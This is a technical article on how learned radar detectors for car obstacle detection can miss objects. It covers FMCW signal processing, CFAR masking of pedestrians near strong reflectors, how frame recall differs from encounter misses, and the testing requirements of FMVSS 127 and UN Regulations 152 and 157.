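# Robustness of learned radar sensing for obstacle detection in autonomous vehicles

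## How car radar works and what neural networks do in it

Automotive radar finds objects around a vehicle by sending out radio waves a few millimetres long and measuring the reflections. Carmakers use it for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car in front, and for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which stops the car when the driver does not. Developers of self-driving cars use it alongside cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Radar measures distance and speed directly, works in the dark, and copes with fog and rain better than either optical sensor, but it shows shape in much less detail. For decades engineers used fixed formulas and thresholds to turn its signal into a list of objects. Neural networks, programs that learn rules from labelled recordings, now do a growing part of that job.

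The most serious failure is when the radar misses an obstacle on the road, such as a stopped lorry or a pedestrian, or detects it too late for the car to stop. False alarms also matter, because braking hard for no reason is dangerous and because most ways of suppressing them make misses more likely. A learned detector is robust if it keeps finding obstacles when conditions differ from those in its training data, for instance when another radar transmits nearby, snow falls, or someone deliberately interferes with the signal. Judging robustness requires knowing at which stages of sensing and processing an echo can be lost.

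### From echo to distance, speed and angle

The usual car radar is an FMCW (frequency-modulated continuous-wave) radar. It transmits a train of chirps, each one a sweep of frequency from low to high. Iovescu and Rao (2020), in *The fundamentals of millimeter wave radar sensors*, a primer from the chipmaker Texas Instruments, give the example of a chirp that starts at 77 GHz and climbs by 4 GHz in 40 microseconds. The echo from an object at distance d arrives after a delay of 2d/c, where c is the speed of light, and by then the transmitter has moved on to a higher frequency. A component called a mixer combines the outgoing and returning waves and puts out the difference between them, the beat frequency. Because the chirp climbs at a constant slope S, the beat frequency is the slope times the delay:

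f = 2dS/c

A less steep chirp that rises 1 GHz in the same 40 microseconds has a slope S of 25 MHz per microsecond. The echo from an object 100 m away arrives 0.67 microseconds after transmission, which produces a beat frequency of 16.7 MHz. At 50 m, the beat frequency is half that. Several objects produce several beat frequencies at once. A Fourier transform, the standard way to split a signal into its component frequencies, separates them, and each frequency corresponds to a distance.

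A radar can distinguish two objects by range only if their beat frequencies differ enough. An observation lasting T seconds can separate frequencies more than 1/T apart. Combined with the formula above, this gives a range resolution of c/(2B), where B is the bandwidth the chirp sweeps. Sweeping 1 GHz gives a resolution of 15 cm, and sweeping 4 GHz gives 3.75 cm. Some car radars sweep less. For *Radar Congestion Study*, a report for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Buller, Wilson and colleagues (2018) worked with two manufacturers to define a generic long-range car radar, which has a bandwidth of 200 MHz and a resolution of 75 cm.

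Car radar measures speed using the Doppler effect. An object approaching at speed v shifts the frequency of its echo by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength, about 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the shift is about 10 kHz. This is too small to measure within one 40-microsecond chirp, which can only separate frequencies at least 25 kHz apart. The shift adds to the beat frequency, as *Direction of Arrival Estimation with Virtual Antenna Array* (2025) explains, and in the 1 GHz example it changes the measured distance by about 6 cm.

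The radar measures speed by comparing one chirp with the next. In 40 microseconds the object comes 0.8 mm closer, which shortens the round trip by 1.6 mm. That is a large part of the 3.9 mm wavelength, so the phase of the echo (its position within the wave's cycle) shifts by about 148 degrees. A second Fourier transform, taken across the chirps, converts this shift into speed. It also separates objects that are at the same distance but move differently. Longer observation gives finer speed resolution, which *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (2019) gives as λ/2KT for wavelength λ and K chirps of length T.

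Measuring speed from phase becomes ambiguous at high speeds, because a rotation of more than half a turn looks the same as a smaller rotation the other way. The largest speed the radar can measure without ambiguity is λ/4T, which is 24 m/s (88 km/h) for chirps 40 microseconds apart. If a car approached a stationary lorry at 108 km/h, the raw reading would show the lorry moving away at 19 m/s. Spacing the chirps more closely raises the limit, but a tester should still check what the limit is for the radar being tested and how the software handles speeds above it.

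A radar needs several antennas to measure angle. A wave arriving from the side reaches one antenna slightly before its neighbour, and the phase difference between them is 2πl·sin(θ)/λ for antennas a distance l apart and an object at angle θ. A third Fourier transform, across the antennas, turns this phase difference into direction. The estimate is best straight ahead and gets worse towards the sides, where the sine curve flattens. It also improves with the number of antennas. The formula in *CARRADA Dataset* (2020), a public collection of labelled radar recordings, gives an angular resolution of about 2/N radians straight ahead for N antennas half a wavelength apart. Designers increase N by using several transmitters, since each pair of transmitter and receiver acts as one antenna of a larger virtual array. Eight transmitters and eight receivers make 64 pairs. If all 64 virtual antennas lay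 along one horizontal line, the radar could separate objects 1.8 degrees apart, which is about 3 m at a distance of 100 m, or roughly the width of a traffic lane.

The generic long-range radar model of Buller and colleagues has an angular resolution of 5 degrees, which is nearly 9 m at a distance of 100 m. Car radar measures distance precisely but sideways position poorly, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked van may well appear at the same angle as the van.

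The three transforms together produce the radar tensor, the full grid of received signal strength over range, speed and angle. The grid in *CARRADA Dataset* has steps of 0.20 m, 0.42 m/s and 0.70 degrees. The angle step appears to be the cell spacing, since 180 degrees divided into 256 steps gives 0.70 degrees. The smallest angle at which the radar can tell two objects apart depends on its antennas. A 4D radar also has antennas stacked vertically, which adds elevation angle to the grid.

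### How strong the echo is

An echo can fall in exactly the right cell and still be too weak to use. The radar equation gives its strength. NHTSA uses it in this form when modelling interference between radars:

Pᵣ = Pₜ Gₜ Gᵣ λ² σ / ((4π)³ R⁴)

Pᵣ is the received power and Pₜ the transmitted power. The two G terms are the antenna gains, which measure how tightly each antenna concentrates its beam. R is the distance, and σ is the radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the object reflects radar back to the sensor. Echo power rises in proportion to the radar cross-section and falls with the fourth power of distance, because the wave spreads out with the square of the distance on the way to the object and the reflection does the same on the way back. Doubling the distance leaves one sixteenth of the power, a loss of 12 dB. If the generic long-range radar transmits 1 watt at a target with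 a cross-section of one square metre 100 m away, it receives about 0.00000000002 watts back.

Engineers quote radar cross-sections in dBsm, decibels relative to one square metre, so 0 dBsm is 1 m², 10 dBsm is 10 m² and −10 dBsm is 0.1 m². A cross-section is an equivalent area and can be far from the object's real size. In *Characterization and Evaluation of a Prototype Forward-Looking Automotive Radar*, Gilbert, Zoratti and colleagues (1997) measured vehicles, a person and some roadside objects on a turntable range for NHTSA. They measured at 94 GHz, somewhat above today's 76–81 GHz band, so their values are more useful as a guide to the spread than as figures for a specification. *Improved estimation of automotive radar signal strength*, an article on the engineering trade site Microcontroller Tips, gives a figure for an ordinary car.

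| Object | Radar cross-section | As an area | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep Wrangler, exactly side-on | up to about +40 dBsm | 10,000 m² | Gilbert and colleagues |
| Car at 60 m | about 10 dBsm | 10 m² | Microcontroller Tips |
| Person | about −5 dBsm | 0.3 m² | Gilbert and colleagues |
| Stop sign turned 45 degrees | down to −10 dBsm | 0.1 m² | Gilbert and colleagues |
| Same car at 5–8 m, as reported by the radar | about −10 dBsm | 0.1 m² | Microcontroller Tips |

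Received power falls with the fourth power of range, so these differences in radar cross-section produce proportionally smaller differences in detection range. Buller and colleagues treat a radar that reaches its target performance on a 0 dBsm object at 100 m as equivalent to one that does so on a 10 dBsm object at 175 m. By the same rule, it would reach that performance on a −5 dBsm person at about 75 m and on a −10 dBsm object at about 56 m. Texas Instruments reports the same ordering in hardware tests, where its evaluation boards detected a car at all thirteen test distances up to 199 m and a motorbike at eight of them.

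The table omits road debris because reliable values are hard to find. Yamada, Shibao and Kajiwara (2021), in *Radar cross section measurement of road debris in 79 GHz-band*, measured eleven typical kinds and knew of no earlier report. Rutz, Rasshofer and Biebl (2024), in *Radar Cross Section Analysis for Road Debris in Automotive FMCW Radar*, still found that little was known about how debris appears to a modern car radar, although debris accounts for about 35,000 crashes a year in the United States. They set out to calculate its radar cross section from simple shapes. The closest match in the older data is perhaps the angled stop sign, a flat metal sheet that reflects most of the wave away from the radar. A designer who needs a value for a tyre carcass or a fallen ladder will probably have to measure it.

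An object's measured cross-section also changes with its angle to the radar and its distance from it. Flat-sided objects like the Jeep return a sharp peak when square to the radar and far less at other angles, while Gilbert and colleagues found that the cross-sections of rounder objects, including people, vary less. The car's measured cross-section falls from 10 to −10 dBsm as it gets closer because the radar's software applies a formula that holds only at long distances. Microcontroller Tips warns that this could cause a car to be reclassified as a pedestrian.

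Even the dummies that stand in for pedestrians in braking tests vary in how strongly they reflect radar. Rossman, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Pedestrian Test Mannequin Radar Cross-section Repeatability Evaluation*, measured an adult and a child dummy over several days with two production car radars. The dummies' radar cross-sections shifted moderately between sessions, most for the adult dummy when it faced towards or away from the sensor, and for the child dummy in every orientation. Metal reflectors of known cross-section gave steady readings, which suggests that the dummies caused the shifts. The same dummy may therefore reflect radar more strongly in one run of a braking test than in another.

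### CFAR and the point cloud

Most cells in a radar tensor contain only noise. Conventional radars discard those cells with constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which keeps a cell only if its signal is stronger than its neighbours' by a set factor. The few detections that remain, each with a position and a speed, form the point cloud.

In an invented example, noise averages 1 unit of power per cell, and a pedestrian's echo raises one cell to 12. CFAR skips the cell on each side of that one, because a target's echo tends to spill into neighboring cells, and averages the next four in each direction. Those eight cells average 1. Multiplying that average by a factor of 8 gives a threshold of 8, which the pedestrian's 12 exceeds.

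If a car is parked three cells behind the pedestrian in the same beam, its cell reads 380, because a 10 dBsm car returns about 32 times as much power as a −5 dBsm person.

| | Eight neighbours | Their mean | Threshold (× 8) | Cell reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian alone | eight at 1 | 1 | 8 | 12 | kept |
| Pedestrian near the car | seven at 1, one at 380 | 48 | 387 | 12 | dropped |
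| Car near the pedestrian | seven at 1, one at 12 | 2.4 | 19 | 380 | kept |

The pedestrian's echo is as strong as before, but the point cloud now contains only the car. With 75 cm cells, this can happen when a strong reflector is between 1.5 and 3.75 m in front of or behind a weak one. Using the median instead of the mean would keep this pedestrian in the point cloud, because the median of the eight neighbours is still 1. It would not help next to a lorry long enough to fill half the neighbouring cells.

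Strong targets also cause problems before CFAR. Gilbert and colleagues concluded that a car radar must stay sensitive to a −5 dBsm person while a +40 dBsm object is in view, a power ratio of more than 30,000 to one. In motorway tests of a prototype, they identified weakly reflecting vehicles between the radar and a strongly reflecting one as a likely source of missed detections.

A factor of 8 also produces many false detections. Under the usual model, in which noise power follows an exponential distribution, the chance that a cell of pure noise passes is (1 + k/N)^(−N) for a factor k and N neighbours. This is 1 in 256 when k and N are both 8. A map of 256 distances by 128 speeds has 32,768 cells, so each frame would contain an average of 128 false detections. Reducing that to one per frame requires a factor of about 21, and the pedestrian, at 12, would then be missed even with no car nearby.

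Using more neighbours helps up to a point. With very many of them, the noise estimate becomes so steady that a factor of 10.4 gives the same one false alarm per frame, and the radar still detects the pedestrian. But a longer row of neighbours is also more likely to include a parked car. The choice of k and N affects which pedestrians the radar misses, so any account of how a system was tested should report both.

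### Where the networks come in

The simplest place for a network is after these steps, where it classifies objects that the radar has already found. The network in *DeepHybrid* (2022) receives objects after detection and tracking and labels each one a car, a pedestrian, a two-wheeler or "overridable", meaning something a car can safely drive over. The training data came from a test track where a car drove up to each object and braked just before hitting it. The overridable class, which is meant to stop the car braking for harmless objects, included a drinks can and short metal sections that fit between the wheels. It was the largest of the four classes, with 689 tracks compared with 223 for pedestrians. A network in this position cannot recover anything that detection dropped, and it can also cause the car to ignore a real obstacle by labelling it overridable.

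Other networks detect objects directly from the point cloud. Zaumseil, Engert and colleagues (2026), in *Anchor-Based AI Approach for Pre-Crash Object Detection Utilizing Micro-Doppler Signatures*, draw the points as a top-down image and pass it to a network first designed for lidar. The image includes speed, so the network can use micro-Doppler, the pattern of extra speeds that turning wheels add to a vehicle's echo. Because the points are few and flicker from frame to frame, the method spreads each one into its surroundings before the network processes the image. The method estimates an object's position and motion from a single frame, whereas conventional tracking needs several frames to produce a stable estimate. On data from production sensors, it matched conventional trackers in various scenarios and often beat them.

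This dependence on motion makes stationary obstacles harder to recognize. A stopped car has no turning wheels to produce micro-Doppler, and a vehicle crossing the radar's line of sight produces little. *DeepHybrid* reports that its pedestrian dummies were harder to classify for the same reason, since they moved sideways across the car's path.

Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues (2026), in *RADE-Net*, say that CFAR leaves very few points per object in the point cloud, especially for pedestrians and cyclists, too few for a network to learn shape from. Peng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments*, a review of detection in bad weather, favour point clouds because they need less computation and because generating them well can remove noise. One network they cover, RTNH+, removes clutter from rain and snow by combining CFAR with a filter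 for the false side-peaks around strong echoes. The two positions differ over what the discarded cells contain. Discarding them helps the network if they contain only clutter, but in the worked example above they contained a pedestrian.

A network that takes its input before CFAR can still use those cells. RODNet, which researchers at the University of Washington published in 2021, is the best-known early example and has since become a target for attack research. It takes a short sequence of range-angle maps, which are plan views of signal strength, and gives each cell a confidence score for whether a pedestrian, cyclist or car is centred there. Radar maps are very hard to label by eye, so the training labels came largely from a camera, and the network also learns from the errors in those labels.

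A range-angle map does not record height, and it shows motion only as change from one map to the next. Leitgeb and colleagues object to flat maps in general because these maps break the link between where an echo came from and how fast its source was moving. Networks that read the full tensor keep that link but have to process more data. In K-Radar, a public dataset of 35,000 4D radar frames recorded in many kinds of weather, a single tensor takes up 260 MB.

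RADE-Net reduces each radar frame to 21 MB by storing only the strongest return at each speed and the strongest return at each height for every combination of distance and horizontal angle. This loses the link between speed and height, so a cell with a moving car under a fixed overhead sign shows two speeds and two heights, but not which speed belongs to which height. The network then shrinks the map in three steps and enlarges it in three more to combine coarse context with fine position. One output branch scores each cell as the possible centre of an object, and a second fits a 3D box around every centre that scores high enough. On K-Radar, across several weather conditions, RADE-Net improved on the dataset's baseline network by 16.7%.

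The method is not yet ready for use in a car. Computing the reduced tensor alone took 1.1 seconds per frame, in code that Leitgeb and colleagues had not yet optimised for speed. A vehicle at 30 m/s travels 33 m in that time.

*Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) argues that computing the full tensor inside the sensor takes too much computation for a radar with many antennas, because the angle calculation has to be repeated for every cell of distance and speed. Its network starts earlier in the processing chain, with the range-speed maps of the individual antennas, and learns to work out the angles. Networks can also replace CFAR on the range-speed map, or clean the signal before detection, mainly by removing interference from other radars. A cleaning network passes its output to an ordinary detector, so if it removes a weak echo along with the interference, no later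 stage can recover it.

| Input to the network | What it keeps | What it discards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range-speed maps, one per antenna | nearly everything received, with angle still encoded in the phases | almost nothing | *Raw High-Definition Radar for Multi-Task Learning* |
| Full 4D tensor | strength at every distance, speed and pair of angles | usually the phase | RTNH, the K-Radar baseline, in Peng and colleagues |
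| Reduced tensor | a speed profile and a height profile for each position | which speed goes with which height | RADE-Net, by Leitgeb and colleagues |
| Range-angle map | strength in plan view | height and most speed information | RODNet |
| Point cloud | position, speed and strength of cells that passed CFAR | every cell below the threshold | Zaumseil and colleagues |

RADE-Net reads a richer input but still uses a threshold. It keeps a centre only if its confidence exceeds a set value, and raising that value reduces false alarms but increases misses, just as raising k does in CFAR. The CFAR formula gives the false-alarm rate for a stated kind of noise before any road test. Nobody has such a formula for a network's confidence score, so the only way to find its miss rate is to measure it in conditions like those on the road.

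### Moving the processing out of the sensor

Most production radars run the whole processing chain on a small chip inside the sensor and send only points or finished objects to the car's main computer, so a neural network on that computer gets at most a point cloud. The alternative is to send the raw samples to the main computer and do all the processing there.

NVIDIA, which sells such a computer, published figures for its own system in 2026. The system's long-range radar produces 6 MB of raw data per frame, compared with 0.064 MB as a point cloud. Five radars, one at the front and four at the corners, produce about 540 MB of raw data per second, compared with 4.8 MB as point clouds. The company demonstrated the system running in real time with production radars from the supplier ChengTech, and says that removing the processor from each sensor cuts unit cost by over 30% and power use by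 about 20%.

These numbers come from a vendor, and they measure data and hardware, not how many more obstacles a detector finds when it has the raw data. NVIDIA overstates the gain when it describes the roughly hundredfold difference as extra information for the network, because most of what CFAR discards is noise.

Processing the raw samples in the main computer also helps with testing, because engineers can record the range-speed maps and angle maps that a conventional sensor deletes. When a radar that outputs only points misses a pedestrian, the log shows an empty patch of road, and nobody can tell whether the echo was too weak or the threshold too high. If the raw samples were saved, an engineer can look for the echo, change the threshold or the network, and reprocess the same recording.

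## Deciding what the radar must detect, and how reliably

A usable requirement specifies the obstacle, the distance by which the system must have confirmed it, and the share of approaches in which it may fail to do so. The distance is the easiest to derive because it depends on how quickly the car can stop.

### Stopping distance

A car at speed v covers vt metres during a delay of t seconds before the brakes take hold. It then needs v²/(2a) metres to stop at a deceleration of a, so the total is

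d = vt + v²/(2a)

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and firm braking of 6 m/s² on a dry road, the car needs 90 m to stop, covering 15 m during the delay and 75 m while braking. On a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s², it needs 165 m.

| Speed | Dry road, 6 m/s² | Slippery road, 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | 39 m |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | 93 m |
| 108 km/h | 90 m | 165 m |
| 130 km/h | 127 m | 235 m |

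The half second covers computation and the build-up of brake pressure after the system has confirmed the obstacle. If the radar produces 20 frames per second and the software needs five frames to confirm an obstacle, the car travels another 7.5 m at 30 m/s during confirmation. The detector must then start reporting the obstacle at about 98 m for the car to stop in time on a dry road.

The same formula also gives the highest safe speed for a given radar. As worked out earlier, a radar that reaches 100 m on a 0 dBsm object confirms a pedestrian at 75 m. A car with this radar can stop in time from 98 km/h on the dry road and from 71 km/h on the slippery one. The radar detects the angled stop sign at about 56 m, which lowers these speeds to 83 and 61 km/h. A detection range requirement is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the object and the road surface.

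### Frame recall and encounter misses

Developers usually report frame recall, the share of radar frames containing an obstacle in which the detector reports it. One missed frame is harmless if the detector reports the obstacle in the next few, so safety on the road depends on encounter misses, which are whole approaches in which the system does not confirm the obstacle early enough to stop.

Suppose the software confirms an obstacle when it appears in at least three of five consecutive frames. If frames fail independently and the frame recall is r, the chance that a group of five fails the rule is the chance of two detections or fewer:

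(1 − r)⁵ + 5r(1 − r)⁴ + 10r²(1 − r)³

This is about 0.12%, or 1 in 860, with 95% recall and about 16%, or 1 in 6, with 70% recall. A second group of five frames would reduce the figure for 95% recall to about 1 in 750,000, so by this arithmetic even a mediocre detector looks almost infallible after a second or two.

In practice, missed detections are correlated across frames. For example, a pedestrian standing 2 m to the side of a parked car and 2 m nearer to the radar is close enough in range for the parked car's echo to raise the CFAR threshold above the pedestrian's echo. A radar with an angular resolution of 5 degrees cannot separate the two until it is about 23 m away. If the approaching car is travelling at 60 km/h, its radar records about 44 frames between 60 m and 23 m, and may miss the pedestrian in all of them for the same reason. The radar detects the pedestrian well in later frames,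 but by then it is too late to stop, because the car needs 31 m.

Other causes of a miss also last longer than one frame. A flat-sided object keeps nearly the same angle to the radar for most of a straight approach, and a neural network that receives almost the same input twenty times a second will tend to repeat the same error.

The effect on the miss rate can be large even when the average recall stays the same. Suppose the detector has a recall of 99% in 90% of approaches and 59% in the other 10%, where something makes the obstacle hard to detect. The average recall is still 95%, but the three-of-five rule fails in 3.3% of approaches, nearly 30 times the figure for independent frames. If the detector instead detects the obstacle in every frame of 95% of approaches and in no frame of the other 5%, the rule fails in 5% of approaches, and waiting for more frames does not help.

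A tester should therefore count approaches and log the distance at which the system confirmed the obstacle in each one. An approach is a failure if that distance is shorter than the stopping distance. Comparing the failure rate with the formula above also shows how strongly missed detections cluster. If 95% recall comes with a 3% failure rate, the data contain a group of difficult approaches, and the engineers need to find out what they have in common.

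### Why a benchmark score does not settle it

Papers on radar networks mostly report mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1. An evaluator lowers the network's confidence threshold in steps and, at each step, records precision (the share of reported objects that are real) and recall (the share of real objects that the network reports). The area under the curve of precision against recall is the average precision for one class of object, and mAP is the mean over the classes.

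Mean average precision (mAP) is averaged over classes, so it can hide poor performance on one of them. A network with an average precision of 0.90 on cars and 0.50 on pedestrians has the same mAP as one that scores 0.70 on both.

Overall recall also doesn't show how detection varies with distance. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 pedestrians, 800 are within 40 m and 200 are farther away. A network that detects 99% of the near ones and 60% of the far ones has an overall recall of 91%. But a car at 72 km/h needs 43 m to stop, so at that speed the relevant figure is the 60% recall for pedestrians beyond 40 m.

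The score also treats every labelled object as equally important, so missing a car parked on the other side of the road lowers mAP as much as missing one in the lane ahead, although only the second can cause a crash. A box drawn too far from the labelled position counts as an error even if it would have triggered the brakes correctly. mAP also summarises performance over many confidence thresholds, whereas a car uses one at a time. RADE-Net's improvement over the K-Radar baseline is useful evidence that its input format helps, but it doesn't show how many pedestrians the network would detect in time at 60 km/h.

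### The price of fewer misses

A more lenient confirmation rule reduces misses but, like a lower confidence threshold, lets through more false alarms. The table compares three confirmation rules, assuming that frames are independent and that clutter produces a false detection at one spot ahead of the car in 1% of frames.

| Rule | Fails at 95% recall | Fails at 70% recall | Confirms an obstacle that is not there |
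|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 frames | 0.003% | 3% | 1 group in 1,000 |
| 3 of 5 frames | 0.12% | 16% | 1 group in 100,000 |
| 4 of 5 frames | 2.3% | 47% | 1 group in 20 million |

At 20 frames per second, the radar produces 14,400 groups of five frames an hour. The two-of-five rule would confirm a non-existent obstacle about 14 times an hour, the three-of-five rule once in seven hours and the four-of-five rule once in 1,400 hours. Lowering the network's threshold might raise recall from 70% to 95% and false detections from 1% to 5% of frames. Under the three-of-five rule, the failure rate would then drop from 16% to 0.12%, but false confirmations would become almost 120 times as common.

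False detections, like misses, tend to occur in consecutive frames. A metal plate in the road reflects strongly in frame after frame, so a rule that counts frames will not filter it out. The system has to classify the plate as harmless, which risks dismissing a real obstacle.

Hyundai's 2026 recall illustrates the harm false braking can do. The fault was in a camera, but radar involves the same trade-off between missing obstacles and braking unnecessarily. The company recalled 421,078 Tucson and Santa Cruz vehicles in the United States because the front camera's software was too sensitive to objects ahead and braked earlier than drivers expected, according to Auto123's *Hyundai recalls 421,000 Vehicles in U.S. over braking issue*. Hyundai received 376 reports in 18 months, about one for every 1,100 vehicles. Four of these reports involved a following vehicle hitting the back of the Hyundai,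 with four alleged injuries, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026).

The remedy is new software that changes when the system brakes. Braking later leaves less distance to stop, so after a change like this, testers should repeat the tests with real obstacles as well as the false-alarm tests.

The same problem has remained unresolved for much longer in trucks. Land Line's *NHTSA* reports that NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since May 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, and that some of the trucks stopped completely in the traffic lane. Truckers told regulators that guardrails on a bend and the shadow of an overpass had triggered the braking.

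### The American test

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) sets minimum performance for AEB on new cars and light trucks in the United States. Its legal text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the online edition of the federal regulations, requires the car to avoid touching the target in all of these tests:

| Target | Speed of the car under test | Light |
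|---|---|---|
| Stopped car | 10–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the driver also braking | day |
| Car moving at 20 km/h | 40–80 km/h, or 70–100 km/h with the driver also braking | day |
| Car ahead that brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80 km/h, with and without the driver braking | day |
| Adult crossing from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | day and dark |
| Adult crossing from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | day |
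| Child stepping out from behind two parked cars | 10–50 km/h | day |
| Adult standing in the lane, facing away | 10–55 km/h | day and dark |
| Adult walking ahead in the same direction at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | day and dark |

The rule defines daylight as at least 2,000 lux and darkness as at most 0.2 lux, with the headlamps on. In tests above 80 km/h, a driver (in practice usually a machine) presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, hard enough that the pedal alone would slow the car at 0.4 g. Summaries of the rule often say a car must avoid a collision from 62 mph (100 km/h), but at that speed the test includes this braking by the driver.

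The scenario with the child behind the parked cars tests reaction time. At 50 km/h, a sensor in the middle of the bumper first has a clear line to the child when the car is about 23 m away. The car travels 3.5 m during the five frames of confirmation and another 7 m during the half-second delay, which leaves less than 13 m for braking. It must then slow at nearly 8 m/s². The dry test track has enough grip for that, but a wet street may not.

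The standing adult is hard for radar to detect for different reasons. The dummy's legs do not move, so they add no micro-Doppler. The dummy also faces away from the car, and Rossman and colleagues found its reflection unsteady in that orientation, so a marginal radar might pass on one day and fail on another.

Two further tests check for false braking at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate 2.4 m wide and 3.7 m long, like those road crews lay over trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the driver's own braking.

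The gap between the parked cars shows how closely the two kinds of error are linked. A radar with a resolution of 5 degrees can separate reflections 4.5 m apart only within about 52 m. Beyond that distance, the two cars can look like one object in the middle of the lane. At 80 km/h, 52 m is also the stopping distance when braking at 6 m/s², so a system with this radar would have to decide whether to brake for a stopped car at about the moment it could first detect the gap. It can wait longer if it brakes harder, or it can use a camera or a radar with finer resolution.

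Passing FMVSS 127 is limited evidence that a car's radar is reliable. The standard tests the whole car, so a camera may have found the target while the radar missed it. The track is dry, with no rain or fog, no overhead signs or bridges, and no objects within 7.4 m of the car's path other than those the test calls for, so most of the masking described above cannot happen. The only targets are cars and pedestrians, which leaves out cyclists, motorbikes and debris. AEB must operate at up to 145 km/h for a vehicle ahead, but no test goes above 100 km/h.

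The standard also does not specify a permitted miss rate or how many times to repeat a run, although a car must pass at any speed within the ranges. Developers have to set the miss rate themselves, and proving that a car meets a low one takes far more runs than a compliance test contains.

### The proposed delay

The legal text, as it stood in August 2026, requires compliance for vehicles built from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move that date to 1 September 2031, and the date for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The change is still only a proposal, although the title of NHTSA's press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, implies that it is final. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule.

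The agency's reason is that the technology has improved less than it expected. In preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, AEB systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA does not say which sensors fell short. Since radar works in the dark, the low-light failures suggest that these cars either rely heavily on cameras to recognise pedestrians or have radars that do not detect pedestrians reliably enough to trigger braking on their own.

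Carmakers had opposed the standard from the start. NHTSA rejected most of their objections in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), and in January 2025 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, challenged the standard in court. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that the case has been on hold since February 2025. The group calls the 100 km/h requirement unrealistic and predicts erratic braking if it stays, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a French version of a Reuters report.

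*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that safety campaigners consider the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road users. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year. It is now asking for data on false braking and on whether carmakers can meet the standard, so the final version could change the requirements as well as the date.

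### The United Nations regulations

Many other countries, including EU members, use regulations developed through the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). In these countries, an authority tests and approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, whereas American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* covers AEB in cars and vans. In the version that took effect in January 2020, the system must work between 10 and 60 km/h for a car ahead and between 20 and 60 km/h for a pedestrian, and it must brake at 5 m/s² or more. On a dry road in daylight, it must avoid a stationary car from speeds up to about 40 km/h. Above that speed, it only has to reduce the impact speed. The pedestrian target is a child dummy crossing at 5 km/h. Later amendments made the pedestrian test harder and added a bicycle target.

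These speeds are well below the American ones, and the regulation has no equivalent of the American tests in darkness. A car at 40 km/h can stop in about 16 m, and at that distance even a pedestrian returns a strong echo. Approval under Regulation 152 is therefore little evidence of reliable detection at the edge of a radar's range. Euro NCAP, the European consumer-testing programme, goes further and varies its test scenarios from 2026.

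Under Regulation 152, false braking should not be so common that drivers switch the system off. An amendment in force since September 2021 changed how authorities assess robustness against false reactions, according to *UN R152* (2020), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* applies to automated lane-keeping systems, which drive the car on motorways while the driver does something else. The amendments described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the maximum speed allowed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h. Because no driver is watching the road, the regulation sets a minimum forward detection range, which rises with the system's top speed from 46 m at 60 km/h to 150 m at 130 km/h.

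The 150 m figure agrees with the stopping-distance formula, which gives 148 m for a delay of 0.5 s and a deceleration of 5 m/s². On a road where the car can decelerate at only 3 m/s², it would need 235 m to stop from the same speed. The regulation requires a system to adapt when conditions prevent it from reaching its declared range, for example by driving more slowly in bad weather. For a range of 150 m and a deceleration of 3 m/s², the formula gives a top speed of about 103 km/h.

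## Listing the faults that can make radar miss an obstacle

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a car to adapt when its detection range shortens. The car can do this only if it detects the change, and many faults shorten a radar's range without any obvious sign. A tester therefore needs a list of the faults that can make the radar miss an obstacle, showing how each fault affects the signal and whether the radar can detect the fault. Engineers draw up such lists with three methods, each with a different starting point.

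### Three ways to search for faults

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works upwards from the components. The engineer lists every way each component can fail, one per row, and traces the effect to the next component and finally to the car. For a receiver amplifier that loses gain, the engineer would record that echoes become weaker, that the car confirms pedestrians late, and that a built-in test tone can reveal the loss. Teams often score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then rank the rows by the product of the scores. This ranking can mislead, since a nuisance warning scored 3, 8 and 7 (product 168) ranks above a missed pedestrian scored 9, 2 and 9 (product 162).

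FMEA deals with failures one at a time, so it tends to overlook combinations. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults, describes one such combination. Heat slightly deforms the radar's packaging, which turns its beam. Near reflective walls, the turned beam also produces false echoes whose positions change with temperature.

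Fault tree analysis starts with an accident, such as "car does not brake in time for a pedestrian", and works down to its possible causes. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together. For example, mud on the sensor leads to an unexpected miss only if the blockage check fails to detect it, so an AND gate joins the mud and the failed check. If mud covers the sensor on one trip in 1,000 and the check fails to detect it one time in ten, both happen on one trip in 10,000.

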